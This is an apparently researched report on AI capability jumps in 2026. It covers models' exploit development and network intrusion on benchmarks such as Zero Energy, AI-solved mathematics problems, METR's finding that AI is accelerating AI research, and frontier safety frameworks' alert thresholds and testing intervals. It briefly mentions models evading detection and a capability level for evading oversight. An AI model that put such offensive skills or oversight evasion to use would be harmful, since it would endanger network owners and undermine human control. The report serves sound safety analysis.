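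Designing a good test is representative of research work because someone must decide what is worth measuring before there is anything to check. This also makes reinforcement learning hard to apply, since a researcher who chooses a new direction may not learn for months whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of benchmark-based forecasts, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

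These results cover only a few kinds of task and show where models stood in late 2026. They cannot show whether judgement is improving slowly, quickly or in steps, because there is no earlier series to compare them with.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

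## Sudden gains in hacking and mathematics in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, but fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks. Google DeepMind's continuity premise allows for such uneven progress because it concerns general capability, but even a narrow gain in hacking can lead to serious damage. Language models also produced striking results in mathematics in 2026, although these are harder to interpret as measurements of ability.

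### Claude Mythos Preview

To break into software, an attacker has to find a vulnerability (a flaw in the program) and then write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed). On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it described as a leap in both skills.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits unaided. The table compares Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview. The ExploitGym and ExploitBench results come from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), and the last row comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

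| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: exploits for 898 known flaws, two hours each | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: full control of a browser component, 41 known flaws | 0 | 21 |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average steps completed out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The Firefox result comes closest to the plan's limit on the size of a jump. Besides its full successes, Mythos Preview partly succeeded on 29 attempts, so it made at least 210 attempts and fully succeeded on at most 86%. On ExploitGym, the score rose from about 2% to 17%. That is closer to the move from very poor to mediocre that Shah and colleagues think a laboratory can handle, at least where attackers cannot retry unnoticed.

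ExploitBench also scores 16 intermediate abilities. On that finer scale, Opus 4.6 had already made progress that older models had not, which was an early sign of the gain. But the benchmark did not exist until after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so forecasters could not have used this sign to predict the gain.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A laboratory that tracked only its security-related training would have had no reason to expect the gain.

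Anthropic decided against a general release. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws before similar models spread. It also planned to test new safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model, which would pose less risk if the safeguards failed.

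The continuity premise is supposed to let developers test safeguards on a weaker model first. Here the stronger model arrived before the safeguards, so Anthropic relied on restricting access instead. In October it widened access, with three tiers for security professionals who pass its checks.

### Seven months ahead at exploiting flaws

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) examined the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead,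 with a range of one to five.

The sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did just as well as Mythos Preview on many tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Epoch AI attributes much of the disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the models.

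A seven-month lead is large for a safety team, but it is measured against release dates. If compute grows fourfold each year, the lead corresponds to about 2.2 times as much compute as the trend implied (1.4 to 4.5 times across the 90% range), so extra compute alone could explain the lead.

One benchmark does show a smooth but very steep curve. Cheng and colleagues measured how much money models could steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The total doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since then. Mythos Preview fits the faster trend.

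The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But these organisations had also begun to spend far more on looking for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms overall and judges the severity of flaws better, which still saves people a lot of checking.

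### Whether later models returned to trend

AISI separately tracks the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. It also could not measure well how far the models exceeded the trends, because Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the longest tasks.

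Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend in April, and progress did not fall back to that trend afterward. Its successor, Mythos 5, was already modestly better in June, and by late autumn OpenAI's models had passed a harder test. On the earlier trend, the best models would not have reached Mythos Preview's level until November.

That test was Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, compared with 43 hours and $429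 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI had spent five months building the test. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027. AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration since April will slow down. Zero Energy cannot show how many months ahead of the old trend the new models are, but hacking ability does not seem to have returned to that trend.

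### Small gains that add up to a large one

The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy looks like the jump from complete failure to reliable success that the plan's limit on size excludes. Zero Energy is also a long, complex task, the kind on which Shah and colleagues expected the need for reliability to protect against such jumps. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, but that is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, so it may not have passed 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which makes the result harder to dismiss as luck.

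*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the same two models on separate skills and helps to explain how this could happen. GPT-6 Astra raised the average score from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. These modest gains multiply over a long operation, as in the earlier example of a twenty-step plan.

A safety team that tracked only the separate skills could easily have underestimated the change, and tracking only completed attacks would have given the team no warning.

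Irregular also found a weaker ability that could limit the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. In a well-monitored network, poor evasion might stop an attack that would otherwise work, which is the kind of bottleneck Shah and colleagues expect. It would give little protection to the many organisations that have nobody monitoring their networks.

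The need for human expertise was another possible bottleneck in the spring. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still had to direct the models and check their results. But Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The slowest stage for defenders was repair. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

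The gains have also come close together. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls February's Opus 4.6 a notable jump but doesn't measure it against a trend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts the April models among the largest jumps the institute has observed since it began testing in 2023. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Even excluding Opus 4.6, that is two large surprises in about five months, which is how long AISI needed to build one harder test. Of the three tolerances, these gains strain the one for frequency the most.

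### How far the gains spread beyond hacking

If hacking improved because coding and reasoning did, other abilities should have improved too. In Mythos Preview's system card, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. But the model was not far from the trend on METR's software tasks. AISI calculates that including it shortens the doubling time since late 2024 only from 4.2 months to 4.0. METR had too few long tasks to detect a much larger lead, so this is weak evidence that the model exceeded the trend only in hacking.

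GPT-6 Astra's gain was clearly broader, since it also far outscored GPT-5.6 on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In both hacking and those games, software can check whether an attempt has succeeded. Answers in mathematics can largely be checked too, particularly when a computer verifies a proof. Epoch AI's office tasks and METR's tests of judgement lack such a check, and the best models still did poorly on them in November. The rise therefore seems to extend beyond one field but not to capability in general.

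### Four famous problems

Between May and November 2026, AI settled four well-known open problems:

- On 20 May OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. An internal OpenAI model found ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for a fixed ε above zero.
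- On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, and holds that if such a map meets a simple condition that makes it reversible near every point, a polynomial map can reverse it everywhere.
- In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even good approximate answers are out of reach of any fast algorithm, under a standard assumption in computer science.
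- In November came a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers.

Benchmark trends gave some warning of such results. After the first reasoning models came out, scores on FrontierMath began to rise and progress on Epoch AI's mathematics index sped up. Someone who extrapolated these trends would have expected models to solve much harder problems.

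The trends could not show which open problems would be solved, or when. FrontierMath graders must already know the right answer to mark a response, so a score of 50% or 90% describes performance on problems that people have solved. We don't know where an open problem would fall on that scale. Its difficulty for people is a poor guide, because a counterexample can be very hard to find but easy to confirm. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the new map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and they note that other machine-checked verifications appeared on the day of the announcement.

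### What a solved problem can show

A famous unsolved problem is an extreme case of a pass-or-fail score, because it is a single question that can go from unsolved to solved only once. Suppose a model's chance of solving it in one attempt rises tenfold with each generation, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A company that makes 1,000 independent attempts with each model has a 1% chance of success with the first, 10% with the second and 63% with the third. The public would probably see two models fail and the third succeed, which would look like a sudden jump even though the chance per attempt had risen tenfold each time.

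The date also depends on which questions people ask. The announcement of the Jacobian counterexample credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and the model might have found the counterexample earlier if someone had asked earlier. Companies can also try a model on many open problems and publicise the successes. The model may well solve one of the problems even if it would probably fail on any one chosen in advance.

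Therefore, none of these results can establish a jump in ability on its own. A better test would set a list of open problems in advance and give successive models the same number of attempts at each problem. The share each model solved would then work like an ordinary benchmark score.

How a model solved a problem is more informative than when it did. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematical tools used on the unit distance problem were not new, although applying them to this problem appears to have been. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician outside the company, thought that AI's advantage came partly from its ability to pursue difficult approaches for longer than people can. Both descriptions fit a gradual improvement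 that crossed a threshold.

Other mathematicians emphasised that the result crossed a threshold. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by AI that was exciting in itself. Several experts told OpenAI that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights. The two later results were proofs, so models may have become capable of a different kind of work between July and October, but four problems, each chosen for its fame, are too few to establish this.

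The plan's limit on size cannot be applied to a single problem that a model either solves or does not. Four such results in seven months were frequent by any historical standard, but none needed an emergency safeguard. All four were within mathematics, which is only partly reassuring because other fields depend on it. In early December, Geo News reported that Anthropic's models had found a new way to attack mathematical problems used in encryption, though the company saw no immediate threat.

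### What release dates hide

Trend lines usually place a model at its release date, but models exist inside companies before that. The model that settled the unit distance problem was not public when OpenAI announced the result, so a chart of released models would have omitted it. Many of Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before its announcement. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model reached the Critical level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

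A model can also change substantially before release. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested was an early one, which completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and never completed a second simulated network. A newer version that AISI received later completed the attack in six of ten attempts and the second network in three of ten. A chart with one point per model would not show this improvement.

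Companies wait different lengths of time before publishing a model's results, which can distort the model's apparent lead. An equal wait for every model would shift the whole trend line without changing its slope or any model's lead. But if developers usually publish four months after a model is ready and one company publishes after two, two months of its model's apparent lead come from the earlier announcement. This may have exaggerated Mythos Preview's lead, because Anthropic announced it without first preparing it for general use. A long wait makes public progress look slow until the next release, which then looks like a jump.

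The developer sees many intermediate versions, so progress that is gradual inside the company can look sudden to everyone else. This supports using the continuity premise in a developer's own plans, as long as the developer tests those versions for the right abilities. Outside defenders depend on what the developer tells them and on how long similar abilities take to spread. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. With that lag, restricting Mythos Preview in April would have given defenders until some time between August and November, although AISI warns that open models may not repeat the April gains on the same schedule.

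## Faster progress when AI does the research

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, probably mainly because AI helps with the research. Shah and colleagues count research by AI as an input, so the continuity premise can hold even if abilities make a large jump when measured against calendar time. A doubling of the pace therefore cannot refute the premise by itself.

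### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

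The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses them. Alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace, could explain the results for the public models alone. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump may still be part of the explanation.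 The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

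Outsiders cannot check most of this. They can redraw the graph behind the 1.9, but the 80% rests almost entirely on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter. METR took no payment for the work, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited it in while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a company has some reason to look fast.

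### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI assistance has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they would have to work about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

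The calculation treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements that get more out of the same compute, so their growth rates add. Suppose that software supplied a share s of the old rate of progress and now improves m times as fast, while training compute grows as before. The new pace, as a multiple of the old one, is then

pace = (1 − s) + s × m

For the pace to double, m must equal 1 + 1/s. That makes m 3 if software supplied half of the old progress and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

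Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, using a standard economic formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to speed up by m², or four to nine times, to make software progress m times faster.

The increase from there to ten allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the speed-up may need to be about tenfold, but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

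Saying that AI will make research ten times as fast is a much stronger claim than saying it will have the effect of ten times as many staff. Cotra compares the speedup to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, so that they read, think and talk ten times as fast, as well as code. A company probably could not get the same effect by hiring, because a team of ten does not produce ten times as much useful work per hour as one person.

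### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Better models can speed up the research that produces the next models. Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on whether the extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty of new ideas. Shah and colleagues describe the balance with a model from economics:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly further gains get harder. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then speeds up without limit if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

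The estimates that Shah and colleagues cite do not settle whether λ or β is larger. For computer chess, where the data are best, the ratio λ/β is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas of software, the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it overestimates growth. Still, it shows that the continuity premise permits extreme growth. With a ratio above 1, efficiency would reach infinity at a finite date without any change in the equation relating progress to effort.

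Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages and asks how far METR's findings bear on each:

1. Higher ECI scores give a laboratory more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in scores went with a large rise in labour.
2. More labour adds to total research effort, unless a shortage of compute for experiments holds it back. A doubling of the pace, with no faster growth in compute, rules out the strictest bottleneck theories. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become the limit later.
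3. More effort leads to higher scores. Davidson thinks this link is a little stronger than before, since some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, as it did with reinforcement learning.

Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than it had seemed, but that it is still unclear whether runaway progress would follow.

Only the link from effort to scores corresponds to f, the function that turns inputs into capability. The other two links describe how the inputs grow. Davidson points out that people who doubt that AI labour caused the recent acceleration should conclude instead that research effort has become more productive. The people most sceptical of AI's contribution may therefore hold the view that most damages the continuity premise. If AI labour caused the acceleration, f may not have changed. If neither AI labour nor any other input caused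 it, each unit of input now yields more capability, and Shah and colleagues count that kind of acceleration as a jump if it is drastic enough.

METR's findings also surprised professional forecasters. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revises the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. It calculates from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive version of the project's forecasting model put the chance of this by November below 4%.

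They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the revision, the most bullish member of the group gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their methods give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they warn that they published in a hurry and may have made errors. They have not settled why the earlier model was wrong. If it underestimated how much labour AI would supply, the error was in an input, and the continuity premise could hold even though their dates moved by more than a year.

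### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but laboratories also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI sped up its staff, because an idea is of little use until someone tests it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must speed up by a factor of 5.3 if research compute stays the same, but only by a factor of 2.5 if research compute rises in the same proportion.

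Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so a record of how much compute the company used for experiments could overturn the conclusion. Whether the acceleration came more from AI or from compute matters little for the continuity premise, because research compute is an input just as labour is.

Reinforcement learning is a more troublesome explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page on LessWrong by a pseudonymous author, points out in a comment posted after METR's report that the 2024 acceleration was really in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this account, each company's rate doubled once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and METR measured Anthropic's doubling.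 If AI assistance had doubled the pace a second time, the best score in the industry should now be rising about four times as fast as it did before 2024, and it is not.

METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, because the earlier period would already include OpenAI's faster progress. Alternatively, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

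More data could help separate the explanations. According to dprkay, reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too high to double again. So if reinforcement learning explains the faster pace, Anthropic's line should stay straight and eventually flatten. If the cause is instead AI labour that improves with every model, the line should get steeper, at least until compute for experiments runs short.

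Reinforcement learning challenges the continuity premise more than research compute does. DeepSeek's R1 improved far more than would normally be expected from its extra training compute, and a similar change at Anthropic would mean that f itself had shifted.

The benchmarks may also exaggerate the speed-up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal tests than for those Epoch AI uses, which would inflate Anthropic's index. That index also covers the well-specified tasks that suit reinforcement learning, and Bot Mutiny reports that models are increasingly close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks. If so, progress in general capability has sped up by less than a factor of two, and there is less of a speed-up to explain. The weak results on Epoch AI's office tasks are consistent with this,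 but they come from a single date, so they cannot show a trend.

Ordinary hiring may also have contributed. According to dprkay, 2 of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mention it as one of the biggest factors. Another researcher favours an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

There was a similar argument about OpenAI, whose pretraining loss began to improve faster around March 2026. METR analysed the change in a report of 24 November. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane cause. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem it could apply two years of accumulated research and use spare compute at the same time. gw argues that other explanations should have to improve on this one, without claiming that it is definitely true. If it is true, the change was a jump relative to the inputs of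 that spring, but perhaps not relative to those of the whole two years. The continuity premise does not specify how much time may pass between an input and its effect.

### An input that nobody measures well

Cotra's calculation starts from the observed pace, assumes a stable formula, and infers how much labour went in. This is a reasonable way to estimate labour, but it is not evidence that the formula is stable, because it assumes so. If Anthropic's pace had risen fivefold, with software supplying half of the old progress, the same steps would have implied that labour had sped up 81 times, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and the premise would have looked just as sound. As long as people infer AI labour from the progress it is supposed to explain, they can call almost any acceleration continuous.

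Measuring AI labour independently avoids this problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a suitable measure, called serial labour acceleration. AI gives a fourfold acceleration if a company would be indifferent between keeping the AI and giving it up in exchange for employees who do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

Estimates of this quantity, or similar ones, differ widely. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May judged that AI tools had doubled the value of their work by March. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold gain with the company's latest internal models.

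The table applies Cotra's formula to these figures, on the assumption that half of the earlier progress came from software. It doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find.

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up of labour | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| Anthropic's poll | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff | 12 times | 2.2 times |

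The estimates differ partly because they cover different people, months and models. Whether the inputs explain Anthropic's measured pace of 1.9 depends on which estimate is used. That pace would be far faster than the inputs explain if labour had only doubled in speed, but slightly slower than expected if labour had sped up twelvefold.

Better measurements are hard to get. Anthropic also reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculates that, if code quality has not fallen, coding agents alone must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. Redwood Research thinks a fourfold serial acceleration is very unlikely, regardless of the staff poll. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and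 found that the small sample and the framing of the questions made the results weak evidence.

A randomised trial would normally settle how much AI speeds up developers, and METR has been running one since August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that the results had become unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who refused were probably the most dependent on the tools, so the trial would understate the speed-up.

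The output of research is about as hard to measure as the labour that goes into it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that estimates of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed. It also says that most of this progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

A company could still set up a fair test. Before each new model, it would record its training compute, research compute, number of researchers and the speed-up from AI. To measure the speed-up, it could randomly assign research projects to staff with the newest AI tools or staff with last year's. More people might agree to use last year's tools than to use none. The company would then fit a formula to the data from its past models, including a fixed delay between research and results, and write down a predicted range for the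 next model's score. A score far above that range would count against the premise, and several in a row would be strong evidence against it.

The formula and the delay would have to be set in advance, because anyone who could adjust them later could make the result fit. An outside body would also have to hold the records, because companies keep these figures secret. METR got access to many of them but could not publish what it saw.

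### Schedules that run on the calendar

Even if the premise passed such a test, a safety team could not use it to work out how many months they have. dprkay reads the recent slope on METR's graph as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the acceleration. At those rates, a laboratory that tests for dangerous abilities every six months would now find its models about 14 points stronger each time, up from seven or eight.

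The laboratory can fix this by running its tests after a set gain in capability or a set increase in inputs. Keeping the old spacing of seven or eight points would mean testing about every three months. The team would then need twice the testing capacity, or tests that take half as long to run.

The plan can also tolerate only so many surprises per calendar year. If narrow abilities appear unexpectedly at a steady rate per point gained, doubling the pace of progress doubles the number of surprises in a year. A team that could handle one surprise a year would then face two, even though the number of surprises per unit of input has not changed.

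The plan proposes using AI to speed up safety work, but the speedup depends on how much of the work AI can do. Suppose that building a safeguard takes nine months, and AI does half of the work ten times faster. The other half consists of hiring, trials with human volunteers and outside review, which take as long as before. The job then takes just under five months. Safety work is now 1.8 times as fast, which leaves it slightly behind models that improve 1.9 times as fast. If AI could speed up only a fifth of the work, the job would still take more than seven months.

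Outside evaluators have the greatest difficulty because they may not be able to use the company's best models. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about six points during METR's 11 weeks at the company. That is nearly as large as the gap between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on the ECI, if the two indexes use comparable scales.

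## Whether safety plans leave enough margin

A company relies on the continuity premise whenever it decides how far below a dangerous level of ability to set its warning threshold. If the threshold is close to the dangerous level, one unexpectedly strong model can pass both between two rounds of tests, but if it is far below, the company spends money on safeguards years before it needs them. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published rules on this. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), they were the only three with detailed policies when 16 companies promised to adopt such rules at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

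### Alarms below the critical level

Google DeepMind applies the premise in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which is separate from the long technical plan. It published the current version on 17 April 2026. The framework is built around critical capability levels, the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research done by AI.

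Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company's researchers set the level for cyberattacks. They studied real high-impact attacks and worked with specialists to estimate what each step had cost, and then how much foreseeable advances in AI could reduce those costs.

The company checks how close a model is to a critical level with early-warning evaluations, which test the skills an attacker would need. It also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, and the gap between the two is the safety buffer. When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts assess how far it is from the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards.

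Google DeepMind describes the alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. They are meant to catch a model that might otherwise reach the critical level before the next assessment, so the gap between the threshold and the critical level has to cover the progress expected between assessments. A gap of that size is enough if progress is smooth and the company knows how fast its models are improving.

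The April version also introduced tracked capability levels, which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) updated *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* to say that these levels should help the company notice less extreme risks sooner. One of the two levels so far concerns help with weapons of mass destruction. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade basic oversight and work out the details of its own situation.

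Google DeepMind did not add a tracked level for hacking, although it published the new version ten days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Hacking, the field with the clearest surprises of 2026, therefore still has a single critical level, with one alert threshold just below it.

### Testing intervals, and what replaced them

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, data, computation and better algorithms in a single figure. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still at least one such interval away from a critical level.

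At the fourfold yearly growth used in earlier sections, compute alone takes about 15 months to grow sixfold. Effective compute grows faster because it also includes improvements in algorithms. If these improvements tripled the value of each unit of compute every year, effective compute would grow sixfold in about nine months.

The buffer was about as large as the interval between tests, so it left little room for surprises. A model could fall just below the alarm threshold at one test and reach the critical level as the next test came due. A new training method could use up such a buffer quickly. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, 25 days after V3, and R1's gain was equivalent to training V3 with about five times the compute, which is most of a sixfold buffer.

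*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the company had described these intervals as an aim and had not committed to them. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) dropped the numbers and said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". It also intended to test any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities over its predecessors, a provision aimed directly at jumps.

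Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company would assess each new frontier model before making it available outside Google. It would also assess later versions of a model if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under the April 2026 framework, the company would assess such a later version only if it also believed that the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

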